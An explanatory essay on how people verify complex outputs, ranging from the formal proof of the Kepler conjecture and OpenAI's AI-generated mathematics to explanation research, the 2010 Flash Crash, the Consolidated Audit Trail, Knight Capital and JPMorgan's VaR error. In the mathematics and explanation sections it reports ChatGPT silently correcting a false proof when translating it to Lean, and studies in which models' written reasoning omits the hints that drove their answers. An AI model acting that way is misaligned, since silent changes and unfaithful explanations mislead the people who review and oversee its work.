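The Kepler conjecture shows how far human checking can fail even in mathematics, where it should work best because a written proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof that relied heavily on computer calculations.

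A panel of twelve referees spent years checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture, until they "became exhausted and quit", as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Full publication took nearly eight years. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) write in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the referees had checked many specific assertions in detail and found each one essentially correct. The referees were strongly convinced that the approach was right, but they could not certify every step.

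The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof anyway, and its editors issued a policy for such papers. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they would examine how the authors had guarded against errors, which is closer to approving a system than an output.

Hales wanted to bypass the referees, so in 2003 he announced a project to write a formal proof, in which every step is so explicit that a program, called a proof checker or proof assistant, can confirm that it follows from earlier steps. The project ended in 2014 after about 20 work-years and produced roughly half a million lines of code. The program checks the main part in about five hours on a laptop, but the hardest calculations take about 5,000 hours of processor time. At least three groups, including an anonymous referee, have run the whole check.

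Nobody has to read half a million lines to trust the result. HOL Light, the proof checker the team mainly used, has a core of a few hundred lines, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. Every deduction has to pass through this core, however complicated the program that suggested it. An error elsewhere in the software can block a proof, but it should not let a false one through. Specialists have examined the core closely. Hales and colleagues say that a formal proof in this system is more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one published after ordinary peer review. They did not measure this, and they were judging a kind of proof they had built themselves, but a few hundred lines are certainly easier to examine than half a million.

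The program cannot tell whether the statement it has checked is the one people care about. In the formal version, a packing is a set of points, the centres of balls with radius 1, and any two different points are at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every packing there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, the number of centres inside a sphere of radius *r* is at most

π*r*³/√18 + *c* × *r*²

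A reader can work out why this expresses Kepler's claim. The sphere has *r*³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the number of balls by *r*³ gives the share of the sphere they fill, apart from effects at the edge. That share is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. As the sphere grows, *c*/*r* shrinks towards zero, so this bound approaches π/√18, or about 0.74.

If somebody had typed 3 instead of 2 as the minimum distance, the theorem would still be true, because balls kept further apart fill less space. The program would accept a proof of it, but Kepler's question would remain open. Hales's team simplified the statement as far as they could, even removing the usual mathematical machinery for volume, so that people can check it by eye. They also proved different parts of the theorem in separate sessions and with two different proof assistants, so somebody had to check that the results proved in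 one matched those assumed in another.

Hales rewrote the argument almost completely during the formal proof project, and he and his colleagues say they cannot claim to have verified the original proof, which the referees had read. They also corrected hundreds of small errors. The referees were right to believe the theorem, but they had missed the most significant error, a gap in the hardest part of the text.

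### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, the solution took about 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. The formal version was in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use.

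On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. If each family has one main result, people would have to check more than 200 of them by reading.

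In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI presented its attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that it was hard to establish whether the attempts were correct without expert review.

The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The later Infobae report also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the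 results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs without a formal version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Experts had trouble even deciding what to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his own field, number theory. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Twelve referees had been unable to verify one proof of Kepler's conjecture, even though it was written to be understood.

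A valid formal proof does not guarantee that the written proof it accompanies is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². A reader can refute that proof by trying *x* = 0, where the expression is 1 but the supposed factors give −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid formal proof. Anyone who took that as confirmation of the written argument would have approved a false argument.

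They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one bound on how rapidly an equation's solution can vary, the paper uses four more derivatives (successive rates of change) of the input than of the solution. The formal version needs five, so it proves something weaker than the paper claims. Another bound differs from the paper's in both content and method of proof. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code does not show the written proof to be right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

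According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But mathematicians also want to reuse the steps in the paper, and the formal version does not guarantee that those steps are correct.

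Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve in every case. This means that no software can judge meaning in every case, although a person can still confirm that one short statement means what it should, as readers can with Kepler's. Somebody also has to confirm that the code has no placeholders for missing steps and no extra axioms that assume what it should prove, although software can search for both. People also have to judge whether a result is new or important.

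None of this helps when outsiders have nothing to check. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, mathematicians must rely on the committee's judgement of a text longer than the one that exhausted the Kepler referees.

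### Do explanations make checking cheaper?

Most algorithms produce no proof, so designers give the reviewer an explanation instead. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across the experiments they collected. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld suggest why in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation improves decisions only insofar as it lets the person verify the answer, which an account of how the system reasoned may not do. In a maze, a line drawn from the entrance to the exit is a perfect explanation, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld think that for most decisions, no method of explanation makes the answer this easy to check.

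Their claim explains the credit officer's position. If an explanation of the score lists two unpaid loans, she can check them with the applicant and may discover that they belong to somebody else. If it adds that a short credit history lowered the score by 14 points, she learns something about the model but cannot tell whether 14 is the right number.

Seeing the whole model can even make things worse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help in a series of experiments. Some participants had a model that used two features of an apartment, and others had one that used eight. Half could see the weight given to each feature, while the rest saw only the inputs and the prediction. The models were otherwise equivalent, so any difference came from the presentation.

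Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Participants who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the weights overloaded people with information, and that they may have paid less attention to the apartment itself. The participants were online workers with no stake in the property market, and an experienced valuer might use the weights better. Still, the experiment distinguishes predicting what a model will do from recognising when it is wrong, which designers often treat as one ability.

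Language models add another difficulty because the explanations they write may not describe what produced their answers. Researchers can test this by changing something that should not affect the answer. Relins and Birks cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged worked examples so that the correct option was always the first. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, but gave plausible arguments for their choices that did not mention the pattern. Relins and Birks also cite Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who found such rationalisations in realistic use, without any planted bias.

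In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Because the researchers planted the hints, the test also cannot show how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. It does show that a reviewer can read a model's reasoning carefully, find no fault with it, and still not know why the model gave its answer.

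An unfaithful explanation is harmless if it is a proof. In the polynomial example, nobody needs to know what went on inside ChatGPT, because the Lean code can be checked on its own. An unfaithful explanation is dangerous in cases such as the detective's summary, where the reviewer has no independent check and relies on how reasonable the explanation sounds. Relins and Birks also cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If so, a convincing explanation may be poor evidence that the answer is right.

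### Interpretable models or well-tested opaque ones

If explanations of opaque models are unreliable, an organisation can avoid using such models, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a second, simpler model built to explain the original cannot match it everywhere, because then nobody would need the original. If the two match in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the reviewer does not know which cases those are. Rudin wants developers to build models that people can read directly, and she disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate, at least for data organised into meaningful variables.

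Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS may draw on more than 130 factors, but three short rules based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well. She also mentions cases in which a clerical error in the data led to a wrong COMPAS score. With three rules, a judge or a defendant could recalculate the prediction and find such an error. The bank's stray debts are the same kind of mistake, and the credit officer would have a fair chance of noticing them in a model with a dozen readable variables.

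One reply to Rudin is that people can understand a simple model and still miss its mistakes, as the apartment experiment suggests. Her evidence is also strongest for data in tables. For medical images or free text, developers may have no readable model that performs as well as a complex one, and a hospital that insisted on a readable model might miss more cancers.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should care more about whether a system has proved accurate for its intended use than about whether they can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Patients take both because trials showed that they help. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or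 harmful. London would limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that used the pattern to send asthma patients home would have put them in danger. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same rule, as well as similar ones that nobody had noticed.

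London can answer that the researchers tested the wrong thing. The network accurately predicted deaths under existing care, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen if it changed that care. A trial of the change could have exposed the problem. This is a good answer where someone runs the trial, but many algorithms reach hospitals and banks after testing on past data alone, without the kind of trial that drugs must pass before doctors may prescribe them. Even a good test covers only the conditions in which it took place.

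Rudin's and London's positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different decisions. Rudin's case is strong for credit files, where readable models often do about as well as opaque ones and give the loan officer an analysis she can check in two minutes. London's case is stronger for a scan that no readable model interprets well, provided that somebody has tested the opaque system in the hospital's own conditions. But a radiologist who cannot judge the scan without the system adds little assurance beyond those tests by signing off on its reading.

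## What happened in the 2010 Flash Crash, and why was its cause disputed?

A person can understand every setting of an algorithm she approves and still not know what will happen once other algorithms react to it. On the afternoon of the Flash Crash, 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a simple program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock market futures. Within 15 minutes, the main US share indexes were about 9% below the previous day's close, and some shares traded at a small fraction of their value. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 pm.

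The SEC, which oversees US share trading, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account of events at length and adds a study of the traders involved.

### How one order became a crash

The company owned shares and wanted to protect itself against a fall in their prices, so it sold 75,000 E-mini contracts. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 for each point of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The seller gains when the index falls, which offsets losses on shares.

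The market was already uneasy. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, pointed to bad financial and political news from Europe. By 2 pm the E-mini was 1.8% below the previous close, according to provisional figures from the SEC (2010).

At 2:32 pm the company started an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market over time. It was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

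At first there were enough buyers, including long-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling shares or funds that track the same index, which passed the selling pressure on to the share market. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, also bought, but they do not hold much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which made up about 29% of E-mini trading that day. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 being sold. These traders soon began to sell what they had bought, often to each other.

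These resales mattered because the program based its sales on trading volume, and a contract adds to volume every time it changes hands. For example, if 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to each other until the volume per minute reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them.

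The strength of this feedback depends on how often each contract changes hands. Suppose that other people's trading comes to *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells trades *n* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program sold *S* contracts in the last minute, it now sells

0.09 × (*B* + *n* × *S*)

With *B* at 20,000 and *n* at 5, its sales climb from 1,800 a minute and level off at about 3,270. If *n* is more than about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09), they never level off, because each round of sales creates enough volume to allow a bigger one. The model is crude because it assumes that resales always find buyers, but it shows that a 9% cap may restrain a seller much less than it seems to.

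The real program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. E-mini volume for the day was more than double its average over the previous three days. But liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, can be low even when volume is high. By 2:45:28, the waiting buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

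Duffy (2010), of CME Group, told a Senate committee that just before then, several traders sold a combined 1,100 contracts and the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second. That week, about 500 contracts usually waited at the best price. If as many had waited at each of the next prices down, the sale would have moved the price two or three quarter-point steps instead of 51.

An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, without anyone having to approve the pause or know why prices were falling. The safeguard acts when a chain of stop orders, which sell once the price drops to a set level, would move the price more than six points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with an auction, and the price soon began to recover.

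Individual shares took longer to recover. Their fall had set off stop orders from many small investors, and few people were buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 prices. Some orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny at which nobody expects to trade. The SEC provisionally counted 7.1 million trades in those twenty minutes, so the extreme ones were about 0.3% of the total. The exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, and began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares.

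### What an approver could have caught

Someone at the fund company chose the algorithm and its settings, and the program ran as configured, so a test for malfunction would have found nothing wrong.

Nobody could have approved the sales one by one. The average E-mini trade that day was about five contracts, so the order would have required about 15,000 trades, or 12 to 13 per second for the twenty minutes it took.

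Anyone who read the settings before approving them could have seen that they contained no minimum price, and could have asked what the program would do if the market fell sharply, without knowing anything about high-frequency trading. But the company was selling to protect itself against a falling market, so a minimum price that stopped the program when prices fell would have left the company exposed when it most needed protection.

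An approver might also have seen no reason to object. CME Group called the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice, and presented the 9% target as a way of adapting to liquidity. If she had compared the settings with other large sellers' practice, she would probably have signed. In *The Telltale Trade*, a comment in the trade press, Daly questioned the wisdom of selling so much so quickly with a "fire-and-forget algorithm", but thought it could have happened to anyone.

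She could not have learned from the settings how other traders' programs would respond. A human on the loop would have had better evidence, and the thirteen minutes between the first sale and the pause were long enough to notice a falling price and press a button. But the selling went on after the pause. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes a firm, singled out early in the inquiry, that did nothing but sell between 2:32 and 2:51. Whether stopping sooner would have prevented the worst of the crash depends on what caused it.

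### Five months to explain half an hour

The regulators' inquiry was an audit in which people who had not built the trading programs tried to establish why the market had failed. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) note in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that a preliminary report appeared twelve days after the crash. The list on CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* gives the date of the full findings as 30 September, 147 days after the crash. An advisory committee's recommendations followed in February 2011.

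The futures market was easier to reconstruct. E-minis trade on a single electronic platform, and the exchange records the buyer's and seller's accounts, price, quantity and time for each trade. Kirilenko and colleagues could therefore study all of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded E-minis that week.

Shares traded on many venues, each with its own records. Even the NASDAQ exchanges handled only about a third of the trading in NASDAQ-listed shares at the time. No single database followed an order from the customer through the broker to the exchange that executed it, so the investigators had to reconstruct what happened from separate sources.

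The futures data that Kirilenko and colleagues used also had gaps. The times were accurate only to the second, although a sequence number gave the order of trades within each second. More seriously, the data covered only completed trades, so they omitted cancelled orders, even those that other traders had reacted to.

### Who or what caused it

The regulators' staffs treated the fund company's sale as the trigger. In their account, the program sold into a volatile market where liquidity was already thinning, and its selling used up the available demand.

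CME Group objected that the order was too small to deserve so much blame. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

The official figures support the last of these points. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by the pause, it sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, while the market recovered. The program's heavy selling was therefore not enough by itself to push prices down, and the shortage of buyers at 2:45 also mattered.

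The percentages are less persuasive. Resales among fast traders increase total volume and make any one seller look small. The program also based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its share shrank whenever trading accelerated. If volume jumps from 20,000 contracts in one minute to 60,000 in the next, the 1,800 contracts that the program sells are only 3% of the new total.

A better measure is how much more long-term sellers sold than long-term buyers bought. Kirilenko and colleagues put this difference at 33,944 contracts as prices fell, and the program sold about 35,000 in the same minutes. Without the program's sales, the two sides would have been almost equal if everyone else had traded as they did. Nobody can verify that assumption, but the comparison makes it hard to dismiss the sale as a minor factor. CME Group was also defending its own market, so it had an interest in the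 answer.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program never sent marketable orders, which trade at once with a buyer who is already waiting. If so, the program only offered contracts and waited for buyers to take them, and somebody else must have driven the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best price available. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down during the crash, which would help explain why buyers disappeared.

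Many people suspected the high-frequency traders. To test whether these firms had behaved unusually, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in their holdings each second with price movements in that second and the twenty before it. The relationship was much the same during the fall as on the three previous days. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a small change among these firms, but it was sensitive enough to detect a change among slower intermediaries, which the study calls market makers.

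The fast traders may have contributed to the crash even though they traded as they usually did. On the three days before it, they made about 34% of the sales at a waiting buyer's price, but 55% of the last hundred contracts sold that way before a price drop. Their computers sold quickly to the last buyers at the old price, leaving slower sellers with a worse one. They did much the same on 6 May. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell sharply.

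In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately ahead of everyone else. In the published version, they are more cautious and draw no causal conclusions from the second-by-second comparison, because prices and holdings influence each other.

The agreement between their study and the official report only weakly confirms either, because the two were not produced independently. The regulators' staffs based part of their account of the E-mini market on an early draft of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

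### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities named a new suspect when they accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, of spoofing in the E-mini market. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that other traders see selling pressure that does not exist.

CME Group (2015) responded that it had analysed all activity in its markets during the crash and concluded, "along with regulators", that the futures market was not the cause. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the staff report, which placed the trigger in the E-mini futures market. CME Group also said that it would review any new information and that it supported prosecuting fraud and manipulation.

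To prove spoofing, prosecutors must show what the trader intended, but they need not show that his orders moved the price or caused a crash. The case therefore gives reason to doubt that the first official account was complete, but it does not replace that account. False sell orders could have frightened off buyers and left the fund company's program selling into a thinner market, in which case both contributed. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues cannot show how much such orders mattered, because they would be missing from its data.

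The known facts fit a crash with several causes. The large sale explains where much of the selling came from. The fast traders' limited holdings help explain why the market did not absorb it, and the gaps in the order book explain why the last 1,100 contracts moved the price so far. Nobody has shown how far the price would have fallen if any one of these had been absent.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

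Regulators tried to fill the gaps in the share records with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades. It was still a proposal when the staff report came out. The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016 and required the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, to run the database. Its goal was to let regulators "analyze and reconstruct market events", as Mark Uyeda, then the SEC's acting chairman, put it in the SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025).

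The CAT tracks shares and options, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*. It doesn't cover E-minis, the contracts in which the Flash Crash began, because they are futures. Someone investigating a similar crash would still have to combine share and futures records, but the share records would no longer be scattered across dozens of firms and exchanges.

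Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that the SEC expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. By 2025 the annual cost was over $248 million, mostly because trading and the number of order messages had grown so much. Cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate.

The exchanges and brokers also fought over who should pay. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and an industry group sued over the funding plan. A federal court invalidated it in July 2025 but paused the ruling so the SEC could do an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC approved a revised funding model in March 2026 in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026).

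Another complaint was about privacy, because a database that links trades to named people is an attractive target for hackers. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring firms to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth. The CAT still gives each customer an anonymous code, so investigators can follow one person's trades and look up the name elsewhere.

In April 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for comments on "foundational and existential aspects" of the system. Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* that the exchanges replied that there was "no realistic fallback". In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, called for the SEC to run the database and pay for it from its own budget.

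On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal the rule that makes the exchanges run the CAT, take control of the database itself, and fund it with money from Congress. Firms would report substantially the same information as now. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC still considers the database necessary but finds it hard to administer while it has 29 owners. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and existing reporting continues in the meantime. In August, Accounting Today had reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

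Some of the savings could make later audits harder. The cuts that the SEC approved in March 2026 include shorter periods for keeping data, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Under the November proposal, firms would have to keep their own records of what they report for at least three years, but the authorities took almost five years after the crash to charge Sarao.

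### Why an algorithm acted

Even a perfect record of orders would show what each program did and when, but not why. Kirilenko and colleagues could not tell why some fast traders sold just before prices fell. The firms might have been reacting to changes in other traders' orders or to private information, and their completed trades would look the same either way. A record that included cancelled orders might settle that question, but others would remain.

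For example, investigators can see that high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause. A program might do this because it has reached its holdings limit, because the price has dropped by a set amount, or because its developers programmed it to sell its holdings whenever incoming data look wrong. The sales would look identical in each case. To distinguish between these reasons, investigators need the program's code, its settings and the data it received, or the cooperation of the people who wrote it. Cancelled orders are just as ambiguous, since an honest trader who changes his mind leaves the same record as a spoofer.

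The fund company's program is easier to explain only because investigators learned the rule it followed. They could have worked out from its sales alone that it sold about 9% of recent volume, but not whether the person who chose that figure had considered and rejected a minimum price or had never thought of one. Order records do not contain the reasons for an approval, so a firm that wants an auditor to be able to judge its sign-off has to write them down at the time.

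## What did approvals and warnings achieve at Knight Capital, JPMorgan and Citigroup?

The Flash Crash was hard to explain because it arose from many firms' trading. Three other market failures each began with a mistake inside a single firm, so investigators could establish who had approved what and what those people could see. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after a technician missed one server. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion the same year on trades whose risk an approved model had understated. In May 2022, Citigroup's London business sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake after a trader clicked past 711 warnings.

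### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's system into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account of the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

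The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Once the old code was gone, "yes" was meant to start the new function.

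By then Power Peg no longer worked properly. It originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. The fault did no harm as long as nothing started Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of SMARS's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after the parent orders were complete.

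In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Unwinding these positions cost it roughly $10 million for each minute the fault had lasted. The fault also affected other investors, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

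At 1,500 trades a second, nobody could approve each trade, so the approval that mattered was of the code's installation, and Knight didn't require one. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the episode. A second technician would only have had to confirm that all eight servers held the same code, which didn't require understanding the router.

### Why Knight's staff could not find the fault

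Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Orders for pre-market trading had triggered them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them. An employee who read one might have wondered why a function retired nine years earlier was producing errors, although the word "disabled" could have sounded reassuring.

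When trading began at 9:30, senior staff soon saw that something was wrong because a large position was building up in the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Positions reached the account from several sources, so its total did not show which system was at fault. The monitoring screen displayed positions but not their limits, and it gave no automatic alerts. It also lagged when volume was high, which made its figures inaccurate that morning.

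The technology team therefore had to look for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a sensible first step when software fails. But the earlier version was unsafe. Restoring it exposed the old Power Peg code on those servers too, so more incoming orders set off the same fault.

Knight's staff could have stopped the losses without knowing the cause by disconnecting the router, SMARS, from the market. But Knight had no procedure for such incidents, and the SEC found that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting SMARS on a hunch would have been a serious step for an engineer, because it handled at least 1% of US share trading.

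An automatic limit would have blocked the orders without anyone at Knight having to decide. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. The SEC also noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault whatever its cause. One existing control rejected orders priced too far from the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders had.

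Knight's managers had approved this arrangement. In 2011 compliance staff drew up an inventory of the firm's controls, confirmed that those controls worked as intended, and concluded that Knight met the SEC's rule on market access. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, and a list of working controls could not show which ones were missing. In later reviews, which senior managers had to approve, staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. Eight senior employees then vouched for Knight's compliance, and the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires.

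Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges over SMARS, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

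### JPMorgan's halved volatility

JPMorgan reviewed the model that went wrong. The bank's chief investment office had built an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man behind it the London Whale.

The office measured its risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. Banks commonly cap the VaR of each trading unit, so a model that produces lower figures lets the unit take more risk under the same cap.

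A risk committee approved a new VaR model for the office. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's report on the losses partly blamed a spreadsheet formula error that lowered the office's VaR. The bank's task force reported that the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, according to Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, a second-hand online case study.

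Suppose that the price of a contract rises from 100 to 110. The intended formula gives

(110 − 100) ÷ ((100 + 110) ÷ 2) = 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%

and the spreadsheet's version gives

(110 − 100) ÷ (100 + 110) = 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its proper size. Volatility, which measures how large the changes typically are, was therefore also half its correct value. In the simplest kind of VaR model, a $1 billion position with a daily volatility of 2% has a 95% VaR of about $33 million (1.645 × 2% × $1 billion). With the error, the result would be about $16 million. The bank's total VaR did not necessarily fall by half, because it also depended on how the office's positions offset each other.

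An executive who saw only the final VaR had little chance of noticing the error, because halving every change still leaves turbulent weeks looking riskier than calm ones. The lower figure was also easy to accept because the new model was supposed to measure risk better.

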